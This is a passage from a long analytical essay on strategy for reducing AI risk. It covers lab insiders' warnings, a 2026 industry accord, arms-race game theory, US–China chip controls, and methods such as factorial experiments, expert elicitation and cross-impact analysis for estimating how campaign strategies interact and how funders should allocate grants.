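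Jacob Coxon gave a much blunter warning in September, when he resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him without resigning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The official in the earlier example, who took the researchers' arrival as a sign of care, should take a departure like Coxon's as a sign of the opposite, which only someone who had worked there could give.

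Sceptics reply that this is a poor reason to join. A new employee may never see the most important information, can resign in protest only once, and may keep waiting for clearer proof until it is too late. Meanwhile, the employee's reputation helps the company. Secrecy is another obstacle. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an earlier open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns publicly. They also argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account.

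The press clearly listened to the insiders in 2026, but it is much less clear whether legislators did. Someone could test this by giving officials the same warning, attributed at random to a current employee, a former employee or a campaigner with no ties to the industry. If officials took the warning much more seriously from insiders, that would support the case for working at laboratories. But that influence would have to be weighed against the credibility insiders lend their employers in the years when they say nothing.

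### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

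It looks like it could displace stronger proposals, since it covers the same ground. Several states have considered making outside audits of AI companies compulsory, and a lobbyist can now tell a state senator that the companies already have auditors. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed out weeks earlier that OpenAI was working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere, even as its leaders publicly warned of the dangers.

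If the accord does displace state laws, we would expect audit bills to lose supporters after September 2026, and legislators who change sides to cite the accord. Bills on subjects it leaves out, such as child protection, should not lose support in the same way. This is the same comparison as between the green nudge and the retirement nudge. OpenAI's behaviour would be another clue, because it had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). If the company quietly drops that demand, the accord will look like a substitute for law. If it keeps pressing, and the auditors' reports give Congress a basis for legislation, the accord may have made a law more likely.

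In Washington, however, a binding federal rule may already have been unlikely. If it had only a 5% chance before the signing, the accord cannot have reduced that chance by more than five percentage points. The administration had resisted such rules for reasons unrelated to self-regulation. Three weeks before the accord, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

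## Arms-race signalling: when a hedge changes a rival's choice

A hedge is a second bet that pays off if the first one fails. A farmer can hedge against hail by buying insurance, which does not make hail more likely. A government worried about advanced AI can hedge by building a technological lead while it negotiates an agreement to restrain development, in case the talks fail. But the rival government sees that lead grow while deciding whether to trust the agreement, and may conclude that the other side intends to race and start racing too. Arms-race signalling is a strategy's effect on a rival's belief that it must race, and it can help cause the failure that the hedge insures against.

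### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this to the fact that many of the ways a state protects itself make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain, an island that depended on imports, needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, British leaders saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

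The dilemma gets worse when leaders think their peaceful intentions are obvious, because they then take a rival's protest as proof of guilt. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Reassuring a rival is also a gamble, because leaders can make the opposite mistake, which Jervis also warned about, and underestimate a rival's hostility. In the 1930s, the British were so anxious to avoid a needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

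Jervis identified two conditions that weaken the dilemma. One is that defence has the advantage over attack, so a state can offset a rival's new weapons by spending less than the rival did. The other is that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then show its intentions by buying defensive weapons, such as forts and fixed guns, which cannot cross a border. Others get early warning if it starts buying offensive ones. Delegates at disarmament conferences between the world wars could agree on little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack.

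Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only when enemy planes arrive, yet they made Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel possible by covering the battlefield. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted to be allowed 70% of America's strength in heavy cruisers, but the United States insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said his public would take the difference as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking.

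A lead in AI is more like missiles than forts, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner break into someone else's systems as well as repair its own. Some precautions are easier to recognise as defensive, such as protecting hospital networks or planning for an AI emergency. A government that wants insurance against failed talks could start with these, since they give a rival less reason for alarm.

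People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, a rival has every reason to treat the project as a threat to its existence, and might sabotage or attack the data centres before the project succeeds. The paper does not defend the assumption. If AI instead spreads gradually through many economies, a government has less to fear from coming second and less reason to attack the leader.

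They add that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful as long as companies sell their most capable models as ordinary products.

### A stag hunt between governments

Jervis compared the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag to a rabbit, but if he doubts that the others will stay, he will chase a rabbit himself.

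Suppose two governments each choose between restraining AI development and racing, and the rival values the outcomes like this:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Rival races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the other side restraining. Restraint is then worth 4p to the rival on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above two thirds.

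When the rival thinks the other side is 75% likely to restrain, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so the rival restrains. Suppose the other side then announces a large programme to extend its lead, and the rival's estimate drops to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the rival races. This 15-point drop rules out mutual restraint, even though the rival still likes that outcome best and still thinks the other side will probably restrain.

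The same announcement would have changed nothing if it had lowered the belief from 95% to 80%, or from 50% to 35%. A 15-point fall changes the rival's choice only if the belief starts between about 67% and 82%. An analyst with no idea where the belief started might treat every value from zero to 100% as equally likely, which would make the chance of a change 15%.

This reasoning also requires that the rival prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 5, the rival would race whatever it believed. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round the rival would not cooperate even without the signal. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race could bring war, loss of control over the system, or the end of democracy in the winning country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches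 the same conclusion, but its table of payoffs becomes a stag hunt only after the value of avoiding a race rises from 3 to 5. The rival's choice depends on how its leaders see the stakes, and they may not share either paper's view of the danger.

Officials can also leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did. It left out the case where neither did, so building looked like the sensible choice.

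Inspection makes restraint less risky. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough, restraining alone might be worth 1 to the rival instead of 0. The rival would then need to be only 50% confident that the other side will restrain, so it would keep restraining even after its confidence fell to 60%. Dividing an agreement into small steps helps in a similar way, because a government loses little before it discovers that the other side is cheating.

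### What rivals know about each other

Knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- Chance gives each team a capability c between zero and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
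- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

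If the teams know every team's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. A leader with a close rival cuts precautions until the rival would no longer gain by taking greater risks to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
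|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities. Once they do, sharing that knowledge usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row.

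This is consistent with the case for inspection. The model's information is about how strong the teams are, and the model includes no agreement, whereas a government in a stag hunt needs to know whether the other side is keeping its word. In practice, inspectors who visit a data centre to check an agreement would probably also learn something about the owner's strength. Armstrong and colleagues noted the opposite problem, that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

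That problem matters more in later models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe one another well, each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. Laboratories whose employees have called for pacing could face the same difficulty.

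The 2013 model leaves out most of what a government would want to know about signalling. Capability comes from chance, so no team can build up a lead or alarm another with its decisions. The race also happens all at once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and perfectly clear information. The percentages are useful for comparing cases within the model, but not as forecasts.

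The model also gives a reason to seek a lead, because a team that is further ahead can be more careful. When capabilities are public and e is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 20%, and one who is ahead by 0.8 chooses 80%. But a lead may make the team behind less careful, which is harmless in the model only because that team never wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated race game in which unsafe choices sped up progress. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their personal attitudes to risk. An experimental game is very different from a ministry or a laboratory, but the result is a reason to ask how a lead affects both sides.

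### When strength gives leverage

A lead can also make a rival more willing to agree. The rival may expect to lose the race, or the leader may have something to give up in return for concessions. In the stag hunt, this means the lead changes the rival's payoffs as well as its beliefs.

The confidence the rival needs is L/(L + G), where L is what it loses by restraining instead of racing when the other side races, and G is what it gains by doing so when the other side restrains. In the original example, L is 2 and G is 1, which gives two thirds. In the next table, G stays at 1 and the other two values change.

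| What the lead does | Value if both race | Value of restraining alone | Confidence needed | Choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the rival's belief | 2 | 0 | 67% | Race |
| Makes a race worse for the rival | 1 | 0 | 50% | Restrain |
| Makes restraining alone worse | 2 | −2 | 80% | Race |
| Makes both worse by the same amount | 1 | −1 | 67% | Race |

So a lead can lower the rival's trust to 60% and still produce restraint if it makes a race unattractive enough. But a stronger opponent is usually also more dangerous to a country that has held back. If the lead makes a race and holding back alone worse for the rival by the same amount, the rival needs as much trust as before to hold back, but the lead has reduced that trust.

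Jervis was sceptical of pressure for a related reason. He argued that unless a state can make deadlock the worst outcome for its rival, the rival can refuse to cooperate and is likely to come to see the state as aggressive. He recommended making cooperation more attractive instead, even if that meant making the rival less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued on these grounds that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

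NATO's dual-track decision is a well-known test of whether a military build-up and negotiations can work together. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979, NATO members decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits on such weapons. Talks opened in 1981. The United States proposed that neither side should have any of these missiles, and Soviet negotiators refused. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

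Talks resumed in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987, he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory.

Supporters of the 1979 decision argue that the American missiles gave NATO much more to trade. Soviet leaders turned down the zero option while the missiles were only a plan, and accepted something very close to it once they were in place. Critics answer that the deployment led to a breakdown in talks and some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. They credit the treaty to Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and who might have agreed to it anyway. The sequence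 of events fits both accounts, and we can't observe how the 1980s would have gone without the missiles. Timing also matters, because an estimate of the interaction term between deployment and negotiation would probably have been negative in 1984 but might have been positive in 1988.

NATO's build-up had features that a lead in AI may lack. The alliance announced the missiles four years before deploying them and said what would make it reconsider. Each side could count the other's missiles and watch them being destroyed. A country that promises to give up a lead in AI can switch off its data centres, but its engineers will still know how to build the models.

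### American chip controls and the dialogue with China

The United States has recently pursued both strategies with China. In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analyst Chris McGuire says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

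On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the measures departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures, the state newspaper Global Times reported (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day the two leaders met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* gives the Chinese account). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

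China did not retaliate at once, and on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, says that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. If officials in Beijing blame one faction for the US curbs, they may learn less from the curbs about whether Trump would keep an agreement.

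Chinese companies' responses fit both leverage and signalling. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the developer Moonshot, which puts out a major release about every six months, could take more than a year between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. A slower rival may have less to gain from racing, and controls can slow it regardless of what it believes. But The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers. If those suppliers improve, later controls will give the United States less leverage.

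The dialogue has so far continued despite the controls, but China's willingness to keep talking is weak evidence about whether it would accept restraint, because either side would give up much less by warning its rival about a runaway AI system than by slowing development.

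## How interaction terms can be estimated

People can try some strategies in many places at once, and an experiment can then measure the interaction term directly. The usual design is a factorial experiment, which randomly assigns people or places to four groups: neither strategy, only A, only B, or both. Some interactions can't be tested this way. For example, nobody can rerun November 2026 without the American chip controls to see whether the talks with China would have gone better.

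Suppose researchers want to know whether protests make expert briefings less persuasive. They toss one coin for each state legislator to decide whether activists protest outside the office, and another to decide whether a policy institute gives a briefing. In this invented example, these shares of legislators then support a bill to require audits of AI companies:

| | No protest | Protest |
|---|---|---|
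| No briefing | 20% | 24% |
| Briefing | 40% | 36% |

The briefing adds 20 points without a protest and 12 points with one, so the interaction term is −8 points. Coin tosses determined the groups, so the gap can't be the result of activists choosing offices where the bill was already in trouble.

### How large the experiment must be

The briefing's average effect is 16 points, twice the size of the interaction. At that ratio, an experiment needs 16 times as many people to estimate the interaction as reliably as the average effect, as Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. To estimate the average effect, researchers compare one half of the sample with the other. To estimate the interaction, they combine four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, which doubles the standard error (how far an estimate typically is from the truth). The interaction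 is also half as large, so it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, making up that factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

With about 250 legislators, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the briefing's average effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To detect the interaction as reliably, they would need about 4,000, more than half of all state legislators in the United States. With only 250, they would have a 10% chance of detecting it, and the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average. About a quarter of the time, the estimate would have the wrong sign, suggesting that protests and briefings help each other.

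Strong interference is easier to find. Gelman's factor falls to four if the interaction is as large as the average effect, and to one if it is twice as large, which happens when a protest eliminates the briefing's effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common shortcut of claiming an interaction because the briefing has a significant effect without a protest but not with one. Two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

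Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that the interaction is zero and comparing everyone who got A with everyone who did not, regardless of B. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in five leading journals had done this. When they included the interactions, more than half of the results in those 19 lost statistical significance. Some results lost significance because including interactions makes the estimates less precise, so many of those treatments may still have worked.

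The same shortcut can mislead a funder. In the earlier example, A adds 30 points alone but takes away 3 when B is under way, so averaging gives A a gain of 13.5 points. A funder already backing B would add A because of that average and lose 3 points.

Researchers have run such experiments on real policies. One of the 27, described in the paper's online appendix, is Olken's study of corruption in Indonesian villages. He assigned some villages a higher chance of an outside audit and, independently, invited more people in some villages to meetings where officials had to account for their spending. Protests and briefings could be tested the same way, although news of a protest may reach legislators in the group without one. A technological lead can't be tested this way because no one can randomly assign it to countries.

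### Why past campaigns mislead

Historical records are cheaper, but the people in them chose their strategies for reasons. As the earlier example of public concern showed, a shared reason for using two strategies can make harm look like help. It can also leave an analyst without the cases needed for comparison. If every state with a protest campaign also had an expert campaign, there are no cases of protest alone, and no adjustment can separate the effect of protest from the interaction without a further assumption. Yu and Ding (2023), in *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies*, note that the number of combinations grows so fast that some are rare or missing. Five strategies, each either used or not, give 32 combinations, so the 50 American states would average fewer than two per combination.

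Campaigners may also avoid the combinations they expect to go badly. Suppose protests would lower a laboratory partnership's chance of success by 20 percentage points in half of all states and do no harm in the rest. If local organisers know which states are which and protest only where it is harmless, the records will show no interference. A funder who then paid for protests everywhere would cause the harm the organisers had avoided.

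The records also cover only the kinds of activity that past budgets paid for. Even an exact measurement of how the small marches of 2026 affected legislators would be a poor guide to the effect of a march of 200,000, which might alarm legislators or convince them that voters care. Some of the most important decisions happen only once. Historians can read what Soviet leaders wrote about NATO's missiles and rule out some explanations for the 1987 treaty, but they can't calculate a success rate from one case.

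### Asking experts

Where experiments are impossible and records are thin, an analyst can ask people who know the field. How the analyst asks makes a difference. A sensible procedure for two strategies runs as follows:

1. Define each strategy, its budget, its deadline and what counts as success. Otherwise one expert may picture thirty marchers and another a general strike.
2. Interview the experts one at a time. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) recommends this because experts who hear each other's answers may copy them.
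3. Ask for B's chance of success if nobody pursues A, with a low, a middle and a high figure.
4. Ask for B's chance if people do pursue A, and for the reason behind any change. Then ask how B affects A.
5. Show the experts what their answers imply and let them revise. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) lists frequent feedback as good practice, along with asking for ranges and for conditional answers.
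6. Vary each answer to see which ones change the conclusion, and spend the remaining time on those.

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists making similar estimates for a model of the oesophagus. The work took about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks. The interviewers told the doctors that rough answers were enough at that stage because a later analysis would show which ones needed more care. Words for probabilities turned out to be unreliable, since oncologists talking to patients seem to prefer "improbable" even for events that are almost impossible. An analyst who hears a policy expert call a ban on AI development improbable should therefore ask for a number.

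### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis applies questions like these to a whole set of events. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and used it in a promotional game for an aluminium company. Each card described a future event, a die roll determined whether the event occurred, and the back of the card listed how much the result raised or lowered the chances of other events. Gordon and Hayward programmed the method for a computer in 1968.

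*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a later version of the method in which experts give each event an initial probability and then answer, for every pair, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" A program takes the events in random order and uses random numbers to decide whether each one occurs. After each decision, it adjusts the odds of the other events according to the experts' answers. It repeats the process many times and counts how often each event occurs.

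The random order weakens the influences. In Gordon's chemical industry example, experts judged that a shift to computer-based research would cut the chance of falling returns on conventional research from 20% to 5%. When he made the shift certain, the program gave 13%, about halfway between, because in roughly half the runs it had already determined whether returns would fall before it reached the shift. An analyst studying strategies should apply the full influence, because people decide whether to pursue A before anyone knows how B turns out.

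Gordon also shows how to check whether the answers are coherent. If event n has a 50% chance and event m a 60% chance, the chance that both occur must be between 10% and 50%. The chance of n given m must therefore lie between 17% and 83%. But answers can pass this test and still conflict. In one of his sample tables, event 1 has a 25% chance, or 60% if event 2 occurs. Event 2 has a 40% chance, or 50% if event 1 occurs. The chance that both occur is 24% if calculated from event 2's initial chance (0.4 × 0.6), but 12.5% if calculated from event 1's (0.25 × 0.5).

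These answers contradict each other if they describe which events tend to occur together, but not if they describe causal influence, since event 2 could strongly affect event 1 while event 1 has little effect on event 2. Experts answering Gordon's question have to guess which is meant. For strategies, it is better to ask about B's chances "if people pursue A" than "if A succeeds", because pursuing A can harm B whether or not A succeeds.

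Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle proposed cross-impact balances for experts who would rather not give probabilities. The experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the ratings each state receives from the other factors' states in that scenario. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than its current one. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives an example in which five people who influence one another can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

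An analyst could use cross-impact balances to find which combinations of protest, company policy and law can last. But the method's ratings, such as −2, are not in percentage points, so they do not yield an interaction term on the scale a funder needs. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, lists among the method's limits that it studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

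### Whether the answers are accurate

That limit applies to every method that relies on experts. Gordon wrote that cross-impact analysis assumes conditional judgements are, in some uses, more accurate than plain ones, and called this "unproved". The cancer specialists said they felt comfortable with their interviews, and Weimer-Jehle proved mathematical properties of his calculations, but neither result shows whether the experts were right.

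In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) replaced the experts with one language model, which played five specialists debating Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel had to agree on 1,890 ratings for 15 factors with three states each, a task that would exhaust most human panels. Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that others could trace every decision. A traceable judgement can still be wrong, however, and the five simulated specialists probably share the same mistakes because they come from one model.

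A better test would be to have experts predict the average outcome in each of the four groups of a factorial experiment before the results come in. An analyst could then give more weight to the experts who predicted the interaction well. But this would test them only on strategies that people can repeat, and skill at predicting state legislators may not carry over to predicting the Chinese government.

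### Replacing pairs with shared channels

A full matrix for ten strategies takes 90 judgements, and one for forty takes 1,560. Gordon thought an expert might well fall asleep before finishing. A causal diagram can reduce the work. The analyst draws arrows from each strategy to a few channels, such as public trust, and from each channel to the strategies whose chances depend on it. With two channels, ten strategies need at most 40 judgements and forty need at most 160.

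The saving depends on using channels whose effects add together. In a standard Bayesian network, a causal diagram with probabilities attached, experts have to judge an outcome under every combination of its causes, which means eight combinations for three causes and 1,024 for ten. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* explains that experts make these judgments by remembering similar cases or imagining how events would unfold, and struggle when a combination makes no sense to them.

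The table below gives invented figures for three strategies: a protest campaign to halt AI development, a partnership with a careful laboratory, and a programme to give one country a technological lead. Each channel has a scale from 0 to 100.

| Channel | How the strategies move it | What a 10-point rise does to their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust in AI companies | Protest −10, partnership +10 | Protest −3 points, national lead +2 points |
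| Belief that a race is under way | National lead +10 | Protest −2 points, partnership −3 points |
| Laboratories' openness to outsiders | Protest −20 | Partnership +3 points |

The protest campaign lowers openness by 20 points, and each 10-point drop lowers the partnership's chance by 3 points, so the campaign lowers that chance by 6 points. A strategy's solo figure already includes its effect on its own chance. For three strategies, estimating effects through channels takes more judgements than estimating the six pairs directly, but researchers can test each link separately, for instance by surveying trust before and after a protest. If trust turns out not to change, all the figures that rely on that link change together. However, if the analyst forgets a channel, the estimate leaves out the harm that passes through it.

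### A worked matrix for three strategies

Suppose the protest campaign has a 10% chance of success alone, the partnership 30% and the national lead 20%. With the invented channels above, the chances become:

| | Protest succeeds | Partnership succeeds | National lead succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued alone | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| With protest | – | 24% | 18% |
| With partnership | 7% | – | 22% |
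| With national lead | 8% | 27% | – |

The matrix is not symmetric and need not be, because its entries describe how pursuing one strategy affects another's chance of success. It can still conflict with an expert's other estimates. Suppose no one is pursuing a national lead, and an expert gives the partnership a 20% chance overall, without specifying whether protests take place. This conflicts with the matrix, because the overall chance must lie between the 24% chance with protests and the 30% chance without them. Or the expert might say that, when both strategies are pursued, the protest succeeds in 40% of the cases where the partnership does. Both would then succeed in 0.24 × 0.4 = 9.6% of cases, which is impossible if the protest succeeds in only 7%, so the expert would have to revise at least one of these figures.

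If one success is enough and the successes are independent once the strategies are under way, the totals are:

| Strategies pursued | Chance of at least one success | Same chance with fixed odds | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and partnership | 29.3% | 37.0% | −10.7 points |
| Protest and national lead | 24.6% | 28.0% | −5.4 points |
| Partnership and national lead | 43.1% | 44.0% | −6.9 points |
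| All three | 40.0% | 49.6% | – |

The last row adds the influences on each strategy, which assumes that running all three together has no further effect. Multiplying odds, as Gordon did, gives 40.5% instead. With either method, adding protest raises the total when the national lead is the only other strategy, but lowers it when the partnership is also in the portfolio.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

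Protest and partnership together have a 29.3% chance of success, compared with 30% for the partnership alone. This 0.7-point gap is far smaller than any realistic margin of error. Suppose the experts think that protests would leave the partnership with a chance between 20% and 28%, with all values equally likely. The pair's combined chance then ranges from 25.6% to 33.0%, and it is lower than the partnership's chance alone in 59% of cases. A funder should see that range and percentage along with the middle figure.

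Experts who won't give numbers can still help narrow the range of possible probabilities. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) turns their verbal statements into inequalities and works out which probabilities satisfy them. For example, suppose a partnership has a 30% chance of success without protests. If an expert says that protests hurt partnerships but cut their chances by no more than half, the partnership's chance with protests is between 15% and 30%.

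For a larger matrix, the analyst can draw a random value for every entry from its range, compute the totals, and repeat this thousands of times. Ross and Ross did this with confidence codes from 1 to 5, where a lower code gave a rating a wider spread, and widened the spreads further for later years. But they drew each rating's error separately. If experts misjudge how protests affect public trust, every entry that depends on trust will have a related error, and separate draws let those errors partly cancel out in the totals. Drawing values for the channels instead would keep the errors linked.

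Disagreement between experts needs different handling, because averaging can hide it. Suppose one expert thinks that protests would cut the partnership's chance from 30% to 15%, and another thinks they would raise it to 33% by making laboratories eager for respectable partners. The average is 24%, the figure in the matrix, though neither expert believes it. The pair has a 21% chance of success by the first expert's figures and almost 38% by the second's. An analyst who keeps the two experts' matrices separate can tell the funder that they disagree about whether protests help or harm the partnership.

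## Choosing a portfolio when the interactions are known

Once a funder has estimated each strategy's chance of success and how the strategies change each other's chances, they can compare whole portfolios. Suppose there are three strategies that cost $1 million each. Pursued alone, A has a 30% chance of success, B has 40% and C has 20%. As before, pursuing A cuts B's chance to 10%, while C doesn't affect A or B and isn't affected by them. The funder needs only one success, and the strategies succeed or fail independently once they are under way.

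| Portfolio | Cost | Chance under fixed odds | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $1 million | 40% | 40% |
| A and B | $2 million | 58% | 37% |
| A and C | $2 million | 44% | 44% |
| B and C | $2 million | 52% | 52% |
| All three | $3 million | 66.4% | 49.6% |

A funder with $2 million who assumes fixed odds will choose A and B, although B and C would give 52% instead of 37%. With $3 million, the best choice is still B and C, leaving $1 million unspent. Adding A lowers the total to 49.6%, so it would be a mistake even if A cost nothing.

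### How much money to give each strategy

Funders can usually choose the size of a grant as well as whether to make it. Let pA and pB be the chances of A and B at their current funding. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB), and a small extra sum for A changes it by

(1 − pB) × (gain in pA) + (1 − pA) × (change in pB)

The first part of the formula is the improvement in A's own chance, which matters only if B fails. The second is A's influence on B, which matters only if A fails, and interference makes it negative. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Gupta, 2026) distinguishes a choice's direct effect on value from its indirect effect through the probabilities. Both parts of the formula are indirect effects, and the money spent is the direct effect.

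Suppose B is already fully funded, and spending x million dollars on A gives A a 30% × √x chance of success, so the first dollars help A the most. Over the first million spent on A, B's chance falls at a constant rate, by 30 percentage points in total.

| Money for A | A's chance | B's chance | First part, per extra $10,000 | Second part, per extra $10,000 | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
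| $0 | 0% | 40% | – | – | 40.0% |
| $40,000 | 6% | 38.8% | +0.46 points | −0.28 points | 42.5% |
| $130,000 | 10.8% | 36.1% | +0.27 points | −0.27 points | 43.0% |
| $250,000 | 15% | 32.5% | +0.20 points | −0.26 points | 42.6% |
| $1 million | 30% | 10% | +0.14 points | −0.21 points | 37.0% |

The best grant to A is about $130,000, where the two parts cancel. A strategy that does net harm at full size can therefore be worth funding on a small scale. If the money has other good uses, the funder should stop sooner, once the next dollar would do as much good elsewhere. Funding C as well would multiply both parts by 0.8, so they would still cancel at the same amount.

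Checking only small changes to a grant can miss a much larger grant that works better. Suppose B's chance falls to 10% when A gets $1 million and never goes lower. Beyond that point the second part is zero, so more money for A only helps. With $4 million, A has a 60% chance and the total is 64%, compared with 43% if the funder stops at $130,000. The worst grant is $1 million, because it lowers B's chance as far as it can go without raising A's chance enough to make up for the loss.

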